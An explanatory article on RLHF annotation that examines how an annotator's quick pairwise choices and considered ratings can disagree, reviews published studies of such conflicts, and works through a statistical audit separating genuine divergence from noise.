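# When an annotator's quick choices and considered verdicts disagree

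## The two kinds of verdict and how a reward model uses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people judge favorably. In its original form, the judgments come from annotators, people hired to compare or grade a model's answers. An annotator's verdict on the same two answers can depend on how the developer asks for it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and an annotator has to choose between two answers. Answer A is one plain sentence giving November 1869. Answer B is a well-written paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps and the route to India, but it gives the year as 1859. She picks B after four seconds. Later that week she sees the same two answers with a longer form, which asks her to score each from 1 to 5 and write what is good and bad about it. She writes that B reads better but gives the year the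 digging began, and she scores A at 4 and B at 2.

Her click is a *quick choice*, which an annotator makes in one pass between two answers shown side by side, without having to give reasons. The scores and comments make up a *considered verdict*, the same annotator's judgment of the same answers after more time. The comments alone are a *written evaluation*. This pair is a *conflict* because her two verdicts favour opposite answers.

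In this example, the second verdict is easy to accept as the right one because anyone can look up a year. If B's fault were a slightly pompous tone, it would be much less obvious which of her two verdicts a model should learn from.

### From judgments to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They collect annotators' judgments of its answers and fit a *reward model* to them, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Then the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to raise its scores. In the last step the reward model replaces the annotators, so it applies whatever it learned from their clicks to answers they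 never saw.

Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, RLHF is mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, there is the least to check people's judgments against.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

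P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. To fit the model, developers take each labelled pair and compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

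Suppose the reward model has learned from other data that dates matter, and already scores A in the Suez pair one point above B. It then gives B a 27% chance of being preferred. The loss is 1.31 if the pair is labelled "B" and 0.31 if it is labelled "A". With the label "B", training lowers the loss by pushing r_B up and r_A down, each with a gradient of size σ(r_A − r_B), here 0.73. This size is always above zero, so a "B" label always pushes B's score up relative to A's, and it is greatest when the model is most confident in A. Because this model already favoured A, the mistaken click produces a gradient nearly three times as large as a correct label would have (0.73 against 0.27).

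The formula uses only the chosen answer and the rejected one, so her comment about 1859 has no effect on the result. Even the strength of a choice is often discarded. Some early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that its developers still reduced each response to a binary label before training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting score as standing for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using. If people choose answers for their fluency, the score measures fluency, even if the developers call it something else.

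Developers may have better information in hand and still leave it out of the loss. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had each labeler grade every output separately from 1 to 7 and answer a list of yes-or-no questions, for instance whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The reward model's loss used the pairs that came out of the ranking, minus the ties, and had no term for the grades. (These rankings were hardly quick choices, since the grading came first.)

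Developers can also train a reward model directly on ratings, usually by regression. The loss for each answer is the squared difference between the reward model's score and the annotator's rating, so no pair is needed. On the Suez ratings, regression would pull A's score towards 4 and B's towards 2, the reverse of what training on the click does. The same annotator's judgments of the same two answers can therefore train a reward model to score either answer higher, depending on whether the developer uses the click or the ratings.

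Ratings also lose information, because a five-point scale is coarse and two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of record and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Regression on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0. The plain Bradley–Terry loss on choices reached 91.5, and multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised that to 92.7. These gaps are too small to settle which format to use. They are also only weak evidence about quick choices, because the annotators chose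 only after rating both answers on several qualities, and then had to justify the choice in writing.

### Disagreeing with oneself and disagreeing with others

The Suez annotator disagrees with herself. Most familiar annotation problems involve people who disagree with each other, and the two kinds of disagreement need different treatment.

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each is consistent and none has made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples they read, over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, technical depth or a vague prompt, where neither side was wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar result statistically. It separates the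 difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators, and in its case study those differences, along with stable patterns in who agreed with whom, accounted for much of the disagreement. The usual remedy, taking the majority label, hides the split, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models then favour one answer about as decisively as they do where everyone agreed.

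When one person's verdicts disagree, it raises doubt about the label itself. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated the same side-by-side choices three days later and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the method was the same in both sessions, so a single conflict like the Suez one is weak evidence that the way of asking caused it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that whether a person's response expresses a preference at all is logically prior to how to combine responses from different people. They allow that many comparisons, especially those with a clear gap in quality, probably do express preferences. They worry about ambiguous and value-laden cases, where people may form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient.

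Annotators can agree perfectly with each other even when each one's quick choice conflicts with their considered verdict. If a hundred annotators all click B but all rate A higher on reflection, a developer who checks only agreement between annotators will miss the conflict within each of them.

This is why collecting more annotators does not help with a tendency they share. Write one person's quick leaning towards B as a sum:

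quick leaning = average considered leaning + shared pull + personal taste + momentary slip

Averaging over many people shrinks the last two terms towards zero, since one person's taste or slip offsets another's. The shared pull has the same sign for everybody, so averaging doesn't shrink it. Suppose that 70% of annotators would favour A on reflection, but 60% of quick choices go to B because it is more fluent. In a panel of ten, B fails to win a majority more than a third of the time. In a panel of a thousand, B almost always wins one, so the extra annotators only make the developer surer of the quick answer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the larger panel's choices gives B a lead of about 0.41 points.

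Something like this may have happened in an early OpenAI experiment on summarising articles. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries. They told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the trained models were still what the paper calls "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred their summaries even to human-written ones. The paper suggests one possible explanation, that copying is an easy way to be accurate. It adds that some labelers checked for copying as a fast sign of accuracy, in which case the models had partly learned the labelers' shortcut. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it had no considered verdicts to compare with the choices.

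Allowing for random error in the loss does not correct a bias that annotators share. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps any predicted preference between 5% and 95%. Random answers are equally likely to favor A or B, so this assumption reduces the effect of occasional mistaken clicks but cannot correct for errors that consistently favor one kind of response. Lambert lists several known annotator biases of this kind, including preferences for length, certain formatting, flattery and a strong opening. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'"; the score depends on which comparisons the developers sampled and which label model and loss they used.

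### What changes between the click and the form

The Suez annotator's task changed in three ways between her two verdicts. The second time, she had minutes instead of seconds, scored each answer separately instead of choosing between them, and had to give reasons. Considered verdicts usually differ from quick choices in all three ways at once, which makes a conflict hard to explain. She may have looked up the year because she finally had time. B may have seemed good mainly by contrast with A's single flat sentence, and less good when she scored it on its own. Or she may have mentioned the year because the form required her to name a fault, and a wrong year is about the easiest fault to describe. A developer would want to know which explanation is right, because longer sessions cost more in wages, while a new screen layout costs almost nothing after the first week. Finding out requires changing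 one condition while keeping the other two the same.

Actual projects combine these features in different ways, so a method's name doesn't reliably indicate what the annotators did. Christiano and colleagues used something close to the pure quick choice. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds per pair on average, and gave no reasons. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, annotators scored each answer separately but could see both. Those ratings are therefore further from the opposite extreme than they look, because they were not produced by *rating in isolation*, in which the annotator scores one answer without seeing the other.

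The instructions can change too. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could favour a fluent answer with a wrong date in the first task and reject it in the second. The two verdicts would appear to conflict in the records only because the instructions differed.

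Dual-process theories, as Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe them in *Rethinking fast and slow*, distinguish processing that a stimulus triggers automatically from deliberate processing that uses working memory and can override the first response. Speed tends to go with this distinction but does not define it. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that a choice may be fast because it is easy. A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, adds that even the faster responses in an experiment may be slow enough for deliberation. "Quick" therefore describes how the annotator worked, not what she was thinking. She may have clicked B on a feeling, or she may have weighed the two opening lines with some care and never got as far as the date.

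## How often one annotator's two verdicts conflict

No published study of RLHF annotation seems to have directly measured how often an annotator's quick choices conflict with their considered verdicts. The closest published measurement comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which the same 33 people scored answers one at a time and also chose between them. Their scores and choices conflicted outright on about 12% of pairs. The study changed the task format and did not control the time, so this figure is only a stand-in for the conflict rate between quick and considered judgments.

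### The same people, asked in two ways

Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, half from its "helpful" portion and half from its "harmless" one. Students in a graduate computer science course judged the answers in two tasks. In one, they saw a single answer at a time and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, picked A, B or neither, and said how big the difference was. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation. Two students judged each pair, which gave roughly 1,400 cases where the same student had judged the same pair both ways.

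To compare the tasks, the paper converts the scores into a choice. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as no preference. It then measures in three ways how well each student agreed with herself.

Strict agreement, which required the two verdicts to match exactly, was 60%. For example, a student who clicked B but scored both answers at 3 counts as disagreeing with herself.

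Soft agreement was 88%. This measure treats "no preference" as compatible with any verdict, so the same student now counts as consistent. In the other 12% of pairs, one method favoured A and the other favoured B, and only these are real conflicts. The 28-point difference between the two agreement figures comes from pairs on which only one method produced a preference.

The weighted kappa between an annotator's quick and considered verdicts was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalises a reversal more heavily than a mismatch in which one verdict is a tie. The two verdicts are clearly related, but knowing one still leaves a lot of doubt about the other.

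If these rates carried over to a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a developer who switched from choices to ratings would flip 12,000 labels. Another 28,000 pairs would gain or lose a preference.

The 12% is a share of all pairs, including those where the student had no preference to reverse. The rate must be higher among pairs where both methods picked a winner, and the published numbers let us bound it. Students chose "neither" 20% of the time, so both methods can have tied on at most 20% of pairs. That leaves 40% to 60% of pairs on which the same answer won twice. Reversals therefore make up 17% (12/72) to 23% (12/52) of the pairs where both methods picked a winner.

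When two students judged the same pair by the same method, they contradicted each other on 19% of pairs if both chose and 14% if both rated. A student who switched methods contradicted herself slightly less often than that. Agreement, measured by kappa, was also higher for one student across methods (0.50) than for two students using the same method (0.40 and 0.38).

Dsouza and Kovatchev read their results more pessimistically. They describe agreement across the two tasks as weaker than agreement within each, and suggest that the tasks may measure different things. But agreement across the tasks is weaker only after they remove the pairs on which two annotators differed most, which raises agreement between annotators almost by construction. In the full data, agreement across the tasks is stronger than agreement within each.

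The second statement may well be right, but the design can't establish it. No student did the same task twice, so the 12% includes any reversals a student would have made by answering the same question on two occasions. Repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68% with no change of method, which suggests that such reversals are not a small part of the 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev also point out that the pairs two students disagreed on in one task were mostly different from those they disagreed on in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25, but random slips would produce that pattern too.

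### Where the 60% figure comes from

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a much higher figure that is often cited, with ratings and rankings disagreeing on about 60% of comparisons. This can easily be taken to mean that people contradict themselves more often than not. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites it as disagreement between verdicts "collected from the same annotators".

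Bansal and colleagues recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had 13 rate single answers from 1 to 7 while the other 13 chose between answers. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the verdicts of three of them. It therefore compares one group's ratings with another group's choices and doesn't measure how often one annotator's two verdicts conflict.

The result for people rests on 500 pairs. Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs that received that combination of verdicts.

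| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two panels' verdicts match on 40.6% of pairs (the table's diagonal), and the rest make up the often-quoted 60% that are inconsistent. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI annotator, but its tables have these the other way round.) Only 14.2% of pairs are outright reversals, the sum of two cells (7.8% and 6.4%). On the remaining 45.0%, about three quarters of the inconsistent pairs, one panel had a preference and the other called it a tie.

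The two panels' disagreement is less dramatic than the headline, but still substantial. Both picked a winner on 41.5% of the pairs. They picked opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, which is 34% of the pairs where both picked one. If the verdicts had been unrelated, that 34% would have been about 50%.

Kappa is low as well. Given how often each panel used each label, chance alone would produce a match on 33.1% of pairs:

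0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.331

κ = (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331) ≈ 0.11

This kappa is unweighted, so it treats every mismatch alike. Counting a reversal as four times as serious as a mismatch in which one verdict is a tie raises kappa to about 0.2. That value is fairer to compare with Dsouza and Kovatchev's 0.50, but it is still far lower.

Some of the gap must come from comparing different people. The answers themselves probably contributed too. They all came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and workers scored about 80% of them above the midpoint of the scale, so many pairs must have been close. Averaging and rounding can create further ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they averaged three workers' scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, an answer with scores of 5, 6 and 6 would have tied with one scored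 6, 6 and 7, because both averages round to 6.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed when they all made choices, though their headline doesn't use the result. They compared a fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three, gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so the raters agreed with the choosers about as well as an extra chooser did. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of changing the method, since a panel's verdict is steadier than a single worker's and should be easier to match. Even so, the switch from ratings to choices probably doesn't explain most of the 60%.

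The overall mismatch rate is a poor guide to how often verdicts reverse. In the same paper, the ratings and choices of the AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, mismatched on 58% of pairs, almost the same as the people's, but only 8.9% were reversals. The model produced far more ties than people did, partly because the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its choice.

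Anyone who reports a conflict rate should say how they handled ties. The share of all pairs that reverse predicts how many labels would flip under the other method. The share of decisive pairs that reverse is more relevant to a developer who discards ties before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, as Bansal and colleagues did. When only one of the two verdicts is a tie, the mismatch often reflects only a coarse rating scale, and on a 100-point slider the same person might well have scored one answer slightly higher.

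### Both verdicts in one sitting

Datasets that collect several judgments from each person on the same form show far fewer conflicts. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a rater favoured one answer on at least one criterion and the other on none. The rater's overall choice went against those judgments in 16 of 2,707 MultiPref cases (0.6%). In HUMAINE, a larger dataset with four criteria, it did so in 196 of 22,437 (0.9%).

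Raters' criterion judgments contradicted their own overall choices only 0.6% of the time. When Pan and colleagues replaced a rater's criterion judgments with the average of the other three raters', the rate rose to 28.8%. Individual raters were very consistent with themselves, even though they often disagreed with their peers.

These rates are low partly because the analysis excludes difficult cases, namely pairs where the criteria favoured different answers and pairs where the rater had no overall preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because in 78% of HUMAINE comparisons the criteria all favoured the same answer or were neutral. Even when three criteria favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other, the overall choice went against the three in only 28 of 723 cases.

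A rater who has just marked A as more truthful and more helpful has a reason to choose A overall, since any other choice would look careless. HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators rated both answers before choosing, reports near agreement between ratings and overall choices. Such rates mostly measure whether people fill in a form coherently, and are weak evidence of whether the same person would have made the same choice in four seconds, before thinking about truthfulness.

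One partial remedy is to collect the overall choice first and stop the rater from changing it. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, did this to prevent "post-hoc rationalization". Raters listened to two recordings and submitted an overall preference, which the system locked before showing them questions on six specific qualities. A rater couldn't then revise her overall preference to fit her detailed answers, but she could still adjust those answers to justify it.

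*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement within a single sitting. It had 530 people talk to four language models side by side. In each trial, participants picked a favourite among the four opening replies, then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models and scored each conversation from 0 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues converted those scores into a ranking and compared it with the explicit ranking from the same trial. The same model came first in both rankings in 68.8% of trials. The average Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.57. So on average about 22% of pairs were in opposite orders, or fewer if some scores tied.

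These participants contradicted themselves within one assessment session, about conversations they had just finished. Ranking four conversations consistently is harder than comparing two answers, and nobody filtered out the close cases. These two differences probably explain much of the contrast with MultiPref. The disagreements largely cancelled out across people. The rankings and the scores put the four models in the same overall order, so a developer who compared only the group results would have seen little sign of them.

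The participants chose a favourite after the opening replies, but they had seen several more turns by the time they ranked the models. Someone who changed her mind may have been reacting to worse replies later in the conversation, rather than thinking more carefully about the same ones.

The original PRISM data can't supply the missing comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 participants rated responses on a scale and gave more detailed feedback. After the first turn, the system continued the conversation with whichever model had the highest rating, so a participant's "choice" could never conflict with their rating.

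### When only group totals differ

In one study of ableist language, participants' sentence-by-sentence judgments seem to conflict with their overall preferences. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked disabled people to assess two sets of comments on a short story. GPT-4o had written one set, and the researchers had compiled the other from annotations by disabled participants in an earlier study. They presented both sets as AI-generated. Sentence by sentence, participants' agreement with each annotator averaged 72.3%. When asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human one, and 32.7% had no preference.

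The same participants gave the scores and the overall choice in one survey. The people who wrote the original annotations were a separate group and did neither. The published figures combine all the participants, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's scores conflicted with their own choice. Suppose that, out of every hundred people, the 44 who chose the AI scored it 0.2 points higher and the 23 who chose the human scored the human 0.38 points higher. The average scores would be equal, even though nobody's choice conflicted with their scores.

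The two questions also differed in scope. Participants scored individual comments on individual sentences, while their overall choice took in the whole set, including its layout and its analysis of the story's themes. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants found the AI's comments more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret as a whole. The overall choice was also not a quick one, since participants made it last, after perhaps twenty minutes with the material. The study gives good reason to suspect that scores for the parts can miss something that matters to people, but it doesn't show how often quick and considered verdicts conflict.

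Zhao and colleagues have a better design for measuring how often one annotator's verdicts conflict, though they used paintings instead of chatbot answers. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting scored works from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared pairs of the same works. In the published comparison, the experts agreed with each other more in their choices than in their ratings. The researchers plan to release the individual judgments, and anyone could then calculate how often each expert's choices reversed her own scores.

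The table sets the studies side by side. "Reversals" means opposite winners, and the rates for decisive pairs are calculated from the published totals.

| Study | Verdicts compared | Same people? | Same sitting? | Time controlled? | Treatment of ties | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Single ratings and a choice | Yes | No | No | Reported both strictly and as compatible | 12% reversals; 17–23% of decisive pairs |
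| Bansal and colleagues | Single ratings and a choice | No | No | No | Counted as a third verdict | 14.2% reversals; 34% of decisive pairs |
| Pan and colleagues, MultiPref | Criterion preferences and an overall choice | Yes | Yes | No | Overall ties excluded | 0.6% where the criteria don't conflict |
| Pan and colleagues, HUMAINE | Criterion preferences and an overall choice | Yes | Yes | No | Overall ties excluded | 0.9% where the criteria don't conflict |
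| Kirk and colleagues | Scores and a ranking of four models | Yes | Yes | Minimum conversation time only | Not separated | Different top model in 31.2% of trials |
| Smith and colleagues | Sentence scores and an overall choice | Yes | Yes | No | 32.7% had no preference | Group totals only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single ratings and a choice | Yes | No | Minimum viewing time only | Allowed | Agreement between experts only |

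### Speed and format

None of these studies varies speed and format separately, and no study of RLHF annotation appears to. Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to isolating format, but they neither set time limits nor asked for written reasons, so there is no way to tell how much of their 12% comes from seeing the answers together and how much from spending more or less time on them.

A new format tends to change how long people take, so recording the time is not enough to separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum of five seconds for each painting and ten for each pair, then let the experts work at their own pace. The experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair. Rating both paintings in a pair would therefore take 24 to 92 seconds, which for some experts is far longer than comparing them. If an expert's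 two verdicts differed, the format or the extra time could explain the difference.

When answers are long, a plain choice can take almost as much time as a more detailed verdict. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds when they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked. The researchers think that most of the effort went into reading a difficult question and two long replies. A choice that takes seven minutes is not quick, even if it is recorded as a single click.

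## Testing for divergence beyond ordinary inconsistency

If the Suez annotator made the quick choice again next week, she might click A. Her considered verdict could change too. When both verdicts are a little unreliable, they will conflict on some pairs even if she has one settled preference and neither way of asking biases her answers.

A count of conflicts means little until the developer knows how many to expect from unreliability alone. The *noise baseline* is the rate of conflict that would occur if both verdicts were error-prone reports of one stable preference. A conflict rate above this baseline is evidence of *divergence*, a lasting difference between what the two methods favour. To work out the baseline, the developer needs each method's *test–retest agreement*, the share of pairs on which a person gives the same verdict when asked again in the same way.

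### Running the audit

A developer who audits 200 pairs should draw them at random from the data that will train the reward model. Pairs picked because they look suspicious tend to look better on a second try, whatever the method. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. The researchers had picked 220 of these because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The correlation between the two returning annotators rose from below 0.25 to 0.68. Some of that rise was inevitable, because large disagreements are partly due to slips that won't recur. If the second round had used a slower, more careful method, that method would have been credited with the rise.

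Each annotator gives her two verdicts in separate sessions, say a week apart, and doesn't see the first one during the second. By contrast, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 14 of their participants choose between gambles three times, and reminded them of their first two choices before the third. This is a sensible way to get a settled decision, but it makes the third choice useless as a retest.

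Half of the annotators should start with the quick choice and half with the considered verdict. Someone who looks up the canal's opening date for her considered verdict will still know it when she makes her quick choice a week later. If the conflict rate is much lower among people who started with the considered verdict, something carried over between the sessions. The developer should then rely on the other half, who made their quick choices before any reflection.

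Annotators then judge some pairs again by the same method, to measure test–retest agreement. The time between these repeats should match the time between the quick choice and the considered verdict. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays fixed within one block of trials but may change between blocks, so they treat contradictory answers within a block as errors. On this view, a retest after ten minutes reveals errors, and one after a week also reveals changes of mind. If the two verdicts are a week apart and the retests only ten minutes apart, ordinary changes of mind will look like divergence.

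For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For research, they suggest repeating 20–30% after one or two weeks. By their estimate, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to judge an individual's consistency, but that seems optimistic because someone who agrees with herself on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Pooling the repeats across annotators and estimating one rate per method is safer.

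The remaining precautions are ordinary good practice, but they matter more here because any change between the sessions can look like an effect of the method. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends a small pilot, practice rounds and short tasks. Practice is especially useful because without it, annotators learn the task during the first session. The order of the pairs should also be random. One of the Estonian annotators suspected that reading several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one.

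### Working out the noise baseline

Suppose that an annotator using some method reports the answer she doesn't prefer at rate e. If she judges the same pair twice, her verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong:

test–retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Suppose the audit finds 68% agreement for quick choices and 82% for considered verdicts. Solving for e gives error rates of 0.20 and 0.10. These are lower than the disagreement rates (32% and 18%) because an error on either occasion can cause a mismatch.

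If both methods report the same preference, they conflict when exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong:

noise baseline = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26

Noise alone would therefore produce conflicts on about 52 of the 200 pairs. This treats the errors as independent, which is a substantial assumption.

Now suppose the audit finds 70 conflicts, or 35%. Let d be the share of pairs on which the methods have different stable verdicts, meaning the verdicts that the annotator would give most often under each. On those pairs, a single slip makes the two verdicts match, so they conflict only 74% of the time:

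observed conflict = 0.26(1 − d) + 0.74d

0.35 = 0.26 + 0.48d, so d ≈ 0.19

About 38 of the 200 pairs have stable verdicts that differ. About 28 of these appear among the 70 conflicts, and slips hide the other ten. The remaining conflicts, about 42, are noise, so a researcher who reads all 70 to learn why people change their minds will mostly be reading about slips.

Kraus and Kroll advise comparing annotators by chance-corrected agreement instead of raw percentages. The same correction gives a shortcut to anyone working from published kappas. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the retest kappas are 0.36 and 0.64. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, the expected kappa between the methods would be 0.48, the square root of the product of the retest kappas. The audit's 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.30.

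The 82% in this example is an assumption, but the 68% comes from the 75 repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries. One answer used personal details they had supplied, and the other didn't. When they repeated the comparison without seeing their earlier choice, they chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

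The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest consistency. That comparison makes the model look closer to the limit than it is, because 73.9% agreement implies an error rate of about 15% under the error model above. A predictor that always predicted the annotator's stable preference would therefore match about 85% of the labels.

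The 68% figure is unsuitable for use in other audits. It comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Combined with the assumed 82% for considered verdicts, that range puts the noise baseline between 20% and 35%, and at 35% the example would show no surplus. The pairs were also unusual, because an automatic screen had selected those where personal details made a substantial difference to the answer.

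### How precise the estimate is

The 19% is a rough estimate. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval around the conflict rate runs from 28% to 42%, which implies that 5% to 33% of pairs have different stable verdicts. This range treats the two error rates as known. If each is estimated from 100 repeats, it widens to about 2% to 35%.

If ten people judge 20 pairs each, the results provide less information than 200 independent judgments would, because some people produce more conflicts than others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results would widen the original interval to roughly 0% to 38%. It is better to spread the pairs across many annotators, but however they are spread, the analyst should compute the interval by resampling whole annotators rather than individual pairs. With 1,000 pairs from enough different people, the interval narrows to 13–25% before accounting for retest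 uncertainty.

Repeating both verdicts on every pair may be a better use of money. Each pair then has two quick choices and two considered verdicts, and the analyst can count the pairs where the quick choices match each other and the considered verdicts match each other, but the two kinds of verdict differ. With the error rates above, noise alone would produce only about 8 of these in 200 pairs. If 19% of pairs have different stable verdicts, there should be about 26. Three quarters of the 26 would be real differences, compared with 40% of the ordinary conflicts, so they are also much more useful for explaining why the verdicts differ.

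In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times and used a model with two error rates per problem to separate real inconsistencies from slips. One question was whether people violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The data showed violations of about 3%.

### Which answers gain from a quick choice

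Divergence matters most to a reward model when it has a consistent direction. Suppose that the quick choice went to the longer answer in 47 of the 70 conflicts and to the shorter one in 23. If conflicts were equally likely to go either way, the expected number would be 35, with a standard deviation of √70/2 ≈ 4.18:

z = (47 − 35) / 4.18 ≈ 2.9

Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about six times in a thousand. Training data built from quick choices would favour the longer answer on 24 more pairs than data built from considered verdicts, or 12% of the sample.

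This sign test needs no retests, but it assumes that noise produces equal numbers of conflicts in each direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic made the same assumption when they tested whether errors could explain their gamblers' behaviour. Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that noise produces an even split at all error rates only if true preferences are themselves split 50/50.

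Suppose that annotators have a stable preference for the shorter answer in 70% of pairs. Most of their slips will then be choices of the longer answer, because it is usually the one they don't prefer. Quick choices contain more slips than considered verdicts do, so when the two conflict, the quick choice will more often be the longer answer, even if haste doesn't make length more attractive. With error rates of 0.20 and 0.10, noise produces this kind of conflict on 15% of all pairs and the opposite kind on 11%. The expected share of conflicts in which the quick choice is the longer answer is therefore 58% rather than 50%. Against 58%, the same 47 out of 70 gives a z of only 1.6.

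The analyst can use the retests to correct for this. If considered verdicts favour the longer answer in 34% of pairs and have an error rate of 0.10, the stable share is (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 30%, and the analyst should test against 58%. If the stable share is near half, or if the two error rates are about equal, the plain sign test is fine.

Without retests of the gambling choices, researchers could only estimate error rates by fitting a model. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between a likely modest win and an unlikely large one, and about an hour later to name a selling price for each bet. In 42.5% of cases a student chose the likely win but put a higher price on the large one. The opposite conflict occurred in 3.1%. Braga dropped the 50/50 assumption and let the model use whatever true split and error rates fitted best. In the best fit, students chose wrongly 46% of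 the time and never ranked the prices wrongly, and the model still failed. Retests would have shown directly whether anyone's choices were that close to random.

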